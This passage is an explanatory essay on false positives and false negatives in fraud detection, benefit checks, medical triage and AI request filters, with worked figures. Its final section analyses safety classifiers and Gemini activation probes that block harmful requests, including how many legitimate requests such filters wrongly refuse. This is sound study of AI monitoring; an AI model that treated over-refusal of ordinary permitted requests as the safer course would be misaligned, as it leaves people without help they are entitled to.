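A bank that covers fraud losses will block a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. This saves the bank $8.20 on average, but it costs the shop $30 and the customer $7.20, so together the three are $29 worse off.

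Changing who pays for fraud changes the bank's best policy, even if the model and the thieves stay the same. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat explains that when a cardholder disputes an online purchase, the payment processor takes the money back from the shop. The shop then has a better incentive than the bank because it bears most of the cost of both errors, though it still ignores the customer's $8.

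The customer's loss is also the hardest to measure. Someone whose card is wrongly declined may use another card or buy elsewhere without complaining, so a bank that counts complaints will underestimate its false positives, as platforms do when they count appeals.

### Blocked payments leave no outcome

A bank can't simply look up how many of its blocks were mistakes. Manapat describes how this gap in the record also damages later models:

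1. The company trains a model on past payments. A payment counts as fraud if the cardholder later disputes it, so the company leaves about 60 days for disputes to arrive.
2. It starts blocking every payment that scores above 50.
3. A blocked payment never takes place, so nobody disputes it, and the company never learns whether it was fraudulent.
4. A year later, the company trains a new model on the payments that went through. Much of the obvious fraud is missing from this record because the first model blocked it.

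In Manapat's account, the second model was much worse than the first, both in tests and in use, although the company had used the same method and amount of data. Manapat says fraudsters' changing behaviour did not explain such a large drop.

Suppose that 1,000 new accounts buy gift cards and 800 of the purchases are fraudulent. The first model blocks 950 and lets through the 50 that look most ordinary, of which five are fraudulent. The new training data includes only those 50, so the fraud rate for gift-card purchases from new accounts appears to be 10% instead of 80%. A model trained on this data will underestimate the risk of these purchases, and the fraud will return once that model replaces the old one. Labelling every blocked payment as fraud would not solve the problem, because the new model would learn to repeat the old one's mistakes, and blocking an honest customer would be counted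 as preventing fraud.

Researchers call outcomes that are visible only for some decisions "selective labels". *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists the same problem in lending, school and job admissions, health care and bail decisions like those in the Dane County trial. Insurers have the reverse problem. They learn the truth mainly about the claims they investigate, which are usually the most suspicious ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can mislead them about the characteristics of fraud. It recommends picking claims partly at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud.

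### Letting some suspected fraud through

Stripe's basic remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat gives an example with a million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Outcomes observed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds observed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated frauds in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

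Each payment in the random sample represents 20 that the model flagged, so the 4,000 frauds observed in the sample imply about 80,000 among all flagged payments. The model missed another 10,000, so its recall is 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%. Its precision is 80%. Without the sample, the company would still know about the frauds it missed, but it could not tell whether its blocks had mostly stopped thieves or customers. When the company trains the next model, it gives each sampled payment a weight of 20 to restore flagged payments to their original share of the data. Unlike the weights discussed earlier, this one does not reflect how bad each error is.

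The company lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. At $100 each, they cost $400,000, and the share of fraud it blocks falls from 89% to 84%. In return, 1,000 genuine customers can make their purchases.

Manapat recommends sampling more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and far fewer at the highest scores. The company might let through 30% of payments that score 55, 20% of those that score 65 and only one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score 100. It then weights each payment by one divided by its chance of getting through. Letting through so few high-scoring payments saves money, but a single genuine payment with a score of 100 may count as thousands, which makes the estimates for high scores unreliable. Manapat suggests treating the losses as a monthly budget, for example $10,000. If shops normally pay for fraud, the company should reimburse them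 for losses on these payments, because otherwise they would be paying for its training data.

A bank can also have analysts audit a random sample of automatic decisions. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes letting a system approve or block payments by itself only while recent audits show that its errors are within set limits. Deng tested this on three financial datasets with simulated audits, assuming that error rates stayed stable over time. The system could automate 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of decisions, but analysts still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases. In the third dataset, more than half of that work was auditing decisions that the system could have made alone. Too many audits use up the time that automation was meant to save, but automation starts late if there are too few.

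Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumed limit on how fast that rate can change. Today's outcomes are not yet known, so the audit records are consistent both with a system that is now always right and with one that is now always wrong.

### Britain makes banks refund scam victims

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves, for instance by posing as a builder whose invoice is due. Under a voluntary British code, the firms that had signed up refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%. Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the main rules:

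- The victim's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, less an optional excess of up to £100.
- The firm that received the money pays half of the refund.
- A bank can refuse if the customer did not take enough care, though vulnerable customers have extra protection.
- The rules do not cover international payments, payments to crypto exchanges or most payments between a person's own accounts.

Suppose that holding up a genuine £1,000 payment costs a bank £5 in staff time and goodwill. A receiving bank that used to pay nothing towards refunds had no financial reason to stop a suspicious payment. It now stands to lose £500, so it should hold a payment once the chance of fraud reaches 1%. For a sending bank that used to refund 17% of losses, the threshold falls from 2.9% to 1%. For one that used to refund 68%, the threshold rises from 0.7% to 1%, because another firm now pays half. The rule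 therefore increases the incentive to stop fraud most for firms that had been paying least.

The results partly fit this pattern. Frontier Economics found that losses to APP scams over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The largest reductions were at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

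The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reports a higher refund rate of 88% (£316 million) for the 18 months to March 2026. Its figure covers only claims that firms judged to qualify, about 301,500 of the 438,300 that customers made. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Victims of investment scams often take a long time to notice, so the first-year data leave out some of those losses. Criminals may also have moved to international scams, which the rule does not cover. Those rose by about 8,700 a year, while domestic scams fell by about 34,800.

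### The cost to legitimate payments

A lower threshold should also catch more genuine payments. A separate law, in force since 30 October 2024, lets firms hold a payment for longer when they suspect fraud. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions, delays and account freezes, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But they did not supply comparable figures for payments held, legitimate payments held or false positive rates, so the evaluation could not measure the effect on legitimate payments.

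The indirect evidence is mildly reassuring. The ombudsman received few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the first year. One firm said its checks now stopped fewer genuine payments than at first. This evidence is weak, since few people would complain or change banks over a day's delay. Firms were more worried about business customers, since a hold can delay a payroll or a property purchase.

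Frontier Economics subtracts £44–56 million in extra costs to firms from the £73 million fall in fraud, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million a year. It considers this estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the policy. But the estimate leaves out the harm to customers whose payments firms wrongly held. If each such delay did £10 of harm, between 1.7 and 2.9 million of them a year would cancel the net benefit, and the published data cannot show whether the real number is close to that.

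### When the payment is somebody's income

A customer whose card fails can usually try another. A family whose benefits stop may be unable to pay the rent.

Governments still have good reasons to automate some of their checks. In 2024–25, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 1.4 million advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. They were worth £0.8 billion. Investigating each one by hand would delay money that people need quickly. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that a machine learning model for flagging suspicious requests has saved £4.4 million and is three times as effective as manual sampling at finding high-risk claims. Neither figure shows how many honest claimants had to wait, and the article reports concern about the model's fairness.

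### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment benefits and set penalties. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the state demanded roughly five times what people had received in benefits. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, with results that appear in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

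| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a more widely quoted figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of all fraud findings, had gone through appeals. If the state had relied on appeals to find its mistakes, it would have missed most of them.

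In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. The same finding could be a true positive for overpayment but a false positive for fraud, and the state was punishing people for fraud.

Many other errors arose because the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits. Averaged over the quarter, those wages come to $462 a week, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while claiming. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one batch to this practice. Staff had been involved in every case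 in that batch, but a human check adds little if the reviewer relies on the same misleading number.

Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and by 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took much more care with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a 2025 joint investigation, the model used 15 facts about each applicant, not including gender or ethnic background. Its designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the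 applicant's home.

The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

An innocent non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups differ in the share of members who need investigating, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

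The table also implies a more basic weakness, that the model was only modestly better than picking people at random. The shares of applicants in this data who deserved investigation, calculated from the table, were about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, while the model's precision was 60% and 67% respectively. The bell-curve measure, d′, was about 0.5 for one group and 0.4 for the other, so moving the threshold could not have achieved much.

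The city reweighted the training data by nationality, and in tests the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But when the city used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but each was only about as likely to find a problem as one started by caseworkers.

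The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% is close to the true base rate, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, but notes that this would not explain why the bias changed direction.

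In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the decision to continuing bias, performance no better than that of caseworkers, and political pressure. A council of welfare recipients consulted by the city had also sharply criticised the project. The old process was also unfair, since caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. Amsterdam at least found out how its model erred before relying on it, while Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

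### Child Benefit and airline bookings

The newest audited case involves simple data matching on a much larger scale. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and loses an estimated £270 million a year to fraud and error. Some of that goes to people who have moved abroad, so HMRC began comparing its records with airline travel data. National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares a pilot in 2024 with the first full rollout, which opened enquiries between August and October 2025:

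| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Check for current UK employment | Before payments stopped | After payments stopped |
| Travel records searched | Last 12 months | Last five years |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible, or removed by the employment check | 46% | 59% |

HMRC stopped the payments, then wrote to ask for proof of residence. Of the 23,794 families in the rollout, about 14,000 turned out to be eligible. Some had booked flights they never took, including a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home overland through Ireland. Most of the families who had travelled within Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

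HMRC moved the employment check because it had to use temporary staff and thought they would find the check too complicated. It did not formally assess how the move would affect claimants. The two columns are not strictly comparable. HMRC believes the share of ineligible claimants fell because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, some of the 59% may not have been eligible.

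Across all 6.9 million families, the false positive rate was only about 0.2%. The programme also looks good financially for HMRC, which estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,600 for each ineligible claimant. It expects the whole programme to return £14 for every £1 spent, when the Treasury usually asks for £3. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or 23 pence for each family whose payments it wrongly stopped. It also had to answer more than 22,500 calls, but the families bore most of the cost of its false positives.

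The programme may have been worthwhile even with those costs included, since the wrongful suspensions would have had to do about £4,300 of harm each to cancel out the £60 million. HMRC had also considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly, but that would have burdened millions of people. However, it could have kept most of the savings by checking before it stopped anyone's money.

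HMRC has since moved in that direction. In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, it checks employment first, uses sea and rail records as well as flights, and excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. Claimants have a month to prove their eligibility before payments stop, so most families who are wrongly matched should only have to do some paperwork, not lose their payments. HMRC started with at most 50 new cases a week and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April.

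## Medical triage: more alarms than staff can answer

An emergency department can't choose how many sick people arrive, whereas HMRC could limit itself to 50 new enquiries a week. Emergency staff sort patients by urgency, which is called triage, and can make two kinds of mistake. Under-triage is a false negative, in which a patient who needs urgent care gets too little or gets it too late. Over-triage is a false positive, in which staff rush to a patient who could have waited. Over-triage can also harm a different patient, because a nurse answering a false alarm isn't free to answer a real one.

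### Targets for both errors

An ambulance crew with an injured patient must choose between an ordinary hospital and a trauma centre, which keeps specialist surgeons ready. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a US study in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower in-hospital mortality at top-level trauma centres than at other hospitals. But trauma centres would fill up if crews took everyone there.

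Under the guideline's targets, at most 5% of seriously injured patients should go to a hospital that is not a trauma centre, and at most 35% of patients with minor or moderate injuries should go to one that is. These targets amount to recall of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 35%.

The limit on under-triage is firmer than the limit on over-triage. According to Schellenberg, in *Trauma Team Activation*, the American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centres, treats under-triage below 5% as acceptable and monitors it, but only suggests that over-triage typically runs at 25–35%. The over-triage range also changed from 25–50% in the college's 2006 manual to 25–35% in the 2014 one, and Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, found no study that validated either range.

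The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires every trauma centre to audit both rates. A new edition, released in October 2026, takes effect in October 2027.

### How often hospitals meet them

Hospitals usually miss the target for under-triage. In a systematic review that Newgard and colleagues cite, under-triage ranged from 14% to 34% and over-triage from 12% to 31%, so even the lowest under-triage rate was nearly three times the limit. A Dutch study found 10.9% under-triage and 39.5% over-triage, both above the limits, according to *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*.

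The feasibility formula suggests why. Achieving 95% recall with a 35% false positive rate requires a separation, d′, of about 2.0. An earlier study of the American criteria found 85.8% recall and a 31.3% false positive rate, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. If the bell-curve model holds, crews using those criteria could reduce under-triage to 5% only by raising over-triage to about 53%.

The criteria are a checklist of signs, such as very low blood pressure or a penetrating chest wound, and a crew needs to find only one of them. Newgard and colleagues explain that each sign misses most serious injuries but rarely gives a false alarm, and that recall rises as the list grows. Suppose ten independent signs are each present in 15% of seriously injured patients and 1% of the others. Together they catch 80% of the serious injuries and flag 10% of the other patients. Adding a sign therefore has the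 same effect as slightly lowering the threshold on a score, because it catches more serious injuries but also raises more false alarms.

Staff sometimes fail to call a trauma team, the group of specialists who meet a patient on arrival, even when a patient meets the criteria for one. At a hospital in Tromsø, Norway, 15% of severely injured patients were under-triaged, meaning they did not get a trauma team. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports that 63% of these under-triaged patients had met at least one of the national criteria. If staff had called the team for every patient who met a criterion, under-triage would have fallen to roughly 6%, close to the American target.

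Triage also misses some groups of patients more often than others. Half of seriously injured older adults in the United States are treated outside trauma centres. In Norway, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%) had no trauma team in 2023, and 38 of them died. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* records that 36 of the 38 were over 64 and 37 had been hurt in low-energy falls. A frail person who trips at home can be severely injured without the obvious signs of a car crash.

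### One hospital, two sets of rates

Under-triage and over-triage have more than one definition, and the choice of definition can affect the measured rates more than the hospital's performance does. Davis and colleagues studied 7,031 patients at a trauma centre in Fresno, California, where staff decide whether to call the full trauma team, a smaller one or a consultation. The college's method counts patients as severely injured if they score at least 16 on the Injury Severity Score, which combines scores for the three worst-injured body regions.

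| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, college's method | 1,256 severely injured ÷ 5,157 patients without the full team | 24% |
| Share of severely injured patients without the full team | 1,256 ÷ 2,282 | 55% |
| Over-triage, college's method | 848 less injured ÷ 1,874 patients with the full team | 45% |
| Share of less injured patients with the full team | 848 ÷ 4,749 | 18% |

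The college's over-triage figure is one minus precision, so the centre fails a 35% limit by that method but passes easily by the field guideline's definition. The college's under-triage figure depends heavily on the base rate, so a hospital where 4% of trauma patients were severely injured could meet the 5% limit without ever calling the full team.

Researchers disagree about which under-triage formula is the official one. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* describes the college's denominator as it appears in the table, while *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* divides by all severely injured patients and attributes that formula to the college. By the second formula, under-triage in seven published studies ranged from 15.3% to 84.6%, and none of the studies met the target.

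The injury score is also a poor guide to who needed the team. Nobody can calculate it until doctors have made every diagnosis, usually after the patient has left hospital. In Fresno, 13% of the "over-triaged" patients died, compared with 4% of the "under-triaged" ones. Most of the over-triaged patients who died had arrived dead or close to death and were not fully examined before they died, so their recorded injuries added up to a low score and calling a full team for them counted as a false alarm.

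Davis and colleagues conclude that the under-triaged patients were mostly stable and did well with a smaller team. At Schellenberg's hospital, 16% of patients were under-triaged by the standard definition, but only 14% of those needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding, or died in hospital. Under-triage can still be dangerous when patients show clear warning signs. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* reports that Tignanelli (2018) found 30% mortality among patients who met a criterion for the full team but did not get it, compared with 21% among correctly triaged patients. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the lack of a full team may not explain the whole difference.

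Meeting the 5% target would also take staff and beds that hospitals do not have. Davis and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study suggesting that trauma centres would need five times their capacity, and a national simulation that estimated a 51% increase.

### When another alarm delays a real one

Suppose a nurse covers 200 patients, 10 of whom will deteriorate during the shift, and has time to answer 20 alarms. A strict threshold raises 20 alarms, seven of them real, and the nurse reaches all seven patients. A looser threshold raises 60 alarms, nine of them real. If the nurse answers alarms in the order they arrive, and the real ones are evenly spread, the nurse reaches only three of the nine patients. The looser threshold increases the model's recall from 70% to 90%, but fewer than half as many patients get help in time.

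If all 60 alarms came at once, the nurse could start with the highest scores and still reach the original seven. But alarms arrive throughout the shift, and a nurse who is with one patient can't know that a more serious alarm will sound in ten minutes.

The earlier cost formula uses a fixed harm for every false positive. On a ward, a false alarm does little harm while a nurse is free and much more when every nurse is busy. The best threshold can therefore differ between a quiet morning and a crowded night, even if the model and the harm assigned to a missed patient stay the same. A shortage of beds also makes false positives more harmful. The University of Florida teaching page *Understanding Model Trade-Offs* recommends high recall for cancer screening but fewer false positives for intensive-care admission, where each one takes up a scarce bed.

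*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out the best threshold for flagging patients when staff time is limited. In its model, patients the software does not flag also use up staff time, because someone else may ask for them to be seen. In one example, staff can see 20 of 100 patients, and the chance of asking for a place is 10% for an unflagged patient and 60% for a flagged one. Each patient's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the software ranks everyone perfectly, and staff choose at random when too many people ask. The last column and bottom row of the table below follow from the same assumptions.

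| Share of patients flagged | Requests | Patients seen | Patients seen who needed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 100% | 60 | 20 | 10.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills them all, but flagging 30% does slightly better because the additional high-risk patients take places that would otherwise go to low-risk patients who asked on their own. Above 30%, the software starts to flag people who need care less, and they take places from those who need it more. The best policy would be to flag 60% if staff could see 40 patients, and 30% if they could see only 10.

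Chan and colleagues prove a general rule for large systems. The hospital should flag the larger of two numbers of patients, the number needed to fill every place and the number that makes the average place as valuable as possible. If unflagged patients never ask for a place, the rule is to give the places to the patients with the highest scores.

A simulation tested the rule using records from eight New York hospitals. In it, one physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients, the assistant found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than with the best threshold for the same staffing. To make up that loss without changing the threshold, the hospital would need about 67% more staff time. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients,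 using the model with the lower AUC of the two compared led to 13% more cases being found on average.

These results depend on the chance that a patient needs a check. Chan and colleagues consulted a clinician and estimated it at 10% without a flag and 60% with one. At 10%, about 20 patients per shift need a check even if the software raises no alarms, so an assistant with time for 10 checks is overloaded.

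The model also keeps the 60% constant however many alarms there are. But people who hear many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose staff respond to 90% of alarms when there are 20 per shift but only 50% when there are 60. In the nurse example, they would then respond to 6.3 real alarms at the strict threshold and 4.5 at the loose one, even with unlimited time to answer. Hospitals therefore need to measure how often staff respond, both before and after changing a threshold.

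### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US company whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version before Wong and colleagues (2021) published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital:

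| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of stays |
| Stays with an alarm | 6,971 | 18% of stays |
| Sepsis cases with an alarm | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis cases without an alarm | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |

Precision was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Even this figure overstates the benefit, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 of them had not received timely treatment, or one for every 38 patients who set off an alarm.

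The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Its operating point gives a d′ of about 0.5, similar to that of Amsterdam's welfare model, so no threshold would have made this version good at both finding sepsis and avoiding false alarms.

The second version appears to be much better. In Chan and colleagues' New York data, its AUC was 0.826. Flagging the top 20% of patients gave 66% recall with a false positive rate of 19%, about twice the recall that Wong and colleagues found at a similar false positive rate. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because Chan and colleagues defined sepsis differently and tested whether the model could predict its onset within the next eight hours, whereas the Michigan figures cover whole hospital stays. Chan and colleagues also scored the patients retrospectively, so their study can't show whether the second version's alarms lead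 to faster treatment.

### AI triage in emergency departments

A *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 27 studies estimated how well AI tools that assess patients on arrival detect deterioration and how often they raise false alarms. *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the review. In the four studies that tracked critical illness among adults in emergency departments, the pooled AUC was 0.874. In four direct comparisons, the AI models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of conventional triage.

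The review estimated that for every 10,000 visits, AI would prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness and cause 45 to 120 additional false alarms. That is between one and 10 false alarms for each critically ill patient found, far fewer than the 44 in the million-case example.

Yesil warns that the false alarms could overload trauma bays and exhaust staff, but a department with 200 visits a day would have only one or two of them a day on average. That seems a small burden for finding an additional critically ill patient every day or two at best, and about every four days at worst, unless the alarms tend to come when the department is already full. A bigger concern is that the estimates may not hold, because they come from modelling instead of counts in working hospitals, results varied greatly between sites, and most of the prediction models had not been tested on separate groups of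 patients.

### ChatGPT Health

Some people now ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in Nature Medicine. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's sex and race, to collect 960 answers.

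ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with failing breathing or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when a friend or relative in the description played down the symptoms.

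The chatbot was least accurate on emergencies and on complaints that needed no care. Making it more cautious would reduce its errors on emergencies but increase them on complaints that needed no care.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people normally use the product. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026), a partial repeat with five other language models, gives that objection some support. The original test made the chatbot choose one of four lettered options and did not let it ask questions. In the repeat, all five models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis every time. On an asthma case, correct advice rose from 48% to 80% when the messages were written as a patient might write them. Some models recommended emergency care in their own words but picked a less urgent option when they had to choose a letter.

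The repeat study makes the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real users, but it doesn't show that those users were safe, because it did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Both studies used models from early 2026, and neither followed real patients to see what they did with the advice.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that AI can find more cases without adding many false alarms. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

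Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in 2026, after following the women for two years to count interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
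| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Recall rose by almost seven percentage points while the false positive rate stayed at 1.5%. A lower threshold alone could not have done this. The AI gave radiologists additional evidence, and its scores directed the second reading to the women most likely to have cancer. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings, which freed staff time.

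The trial met its main aim of showing that AI would not lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for higher recall is stronger, although it comes from one country and one AI product.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent more harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that the standard method would have found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause illness. Treating such a cancer harms the patient for no benefit, but specificity does not reflect this harm because the trial counts every confirmed cancer as a correct finding. Telling the two kinds apart would require following the women through later rounds of screening.

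## Filters on requests to AI models

A company that offers an AI model to the public wants to stop every request for help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, without refusing any legitimate request. But a student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may all ask the same question about a virus, and the company rarely learns which of them it helped or refused. In breast screening, by contrast, doctors can follow up an alarm with a biopsy to find out whether the patient has cancer.

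Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and leading developers also run a separate classifier as a filter. It scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold. Blocking a legitimate request is a false positive, and answering a harmful one is a false negative.

### Thousands of wrongful blocks for each hundred attacks

Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 seek help with serious harm, and that its filter catches 95% of those. As with the scanning of private messages, wrongful blocks far outnumber correct ones even when the false positive rate is tiny:

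| False positive rate | 1% | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 100,000 | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 0.25% | 1.9% |

Raising recall from 95% to 99% would stop four more harmful requests a day, which ordinary users would never notice. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would spare them 95,000 wrongful blocks a day. Because misuse is so rare, the share of traffic that a filter blocks, which is the figure companies usually publish, is nearly the same as its false positive rate.

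Wrongful blocks are spread unevenly across subjects. If 1% of requests concern biology or computer security, and all 5,000 wrongful blocks in the last column affect those requests, the filter blocks 5% of legitimate requests on those subjects and none on others.

A company may still have good reason to block so many requests. If it considers answering one request for a weapon a million times as bad as one needless refusal, then under the cost formula it should block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. That would include most questions about growing viruses.

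### Google's weights for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The filters are probes, small classifiers whose input is a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request). The model computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a second language model on every request.

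Kramár and colleagues choose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. The weights are:

- 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, such as general chat and coding
- 5 for false negatives, meaning attacks that the probe misses
- 2 for false positives on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened

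With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if recall rises by more than 10 percentage points for each point added to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. That may look as though Google considers a blocked customer 10 times as bad as a missed attack. But the weights apply to rates, and one percentage point of ordinary traffic contains far more requests than one percentage point of attacks. If a share π of requests are attacks, the implied cost ratio for a single request is:

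cost ratio = (5 ÷ 50) × (1 − π) ÷ π

| Share of requests that are attacks | Cost ratio with a weight of 5 on misses | Cost ratio with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

At the base rate in the earlier example, the weights make one missed attack count 10,000 times as much as one blocked ordinary request. Judging whether the 50-to-5 weighting is reasonable therefore requires an estimate of how common attacks are.

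Kramár and colleagues give two reasons for the weights: attacks are very rare (the paper has "true negatives", evidently a slip), and the filter should almost never flag ordinary requests, though it may occasionally flag a hard negative. However, the weight of 2 on hard negatives did not affect the threshold, because the data used to set the threshold contained only ordinary requests and short attacks. Hard negatives counted only in the final test scores.

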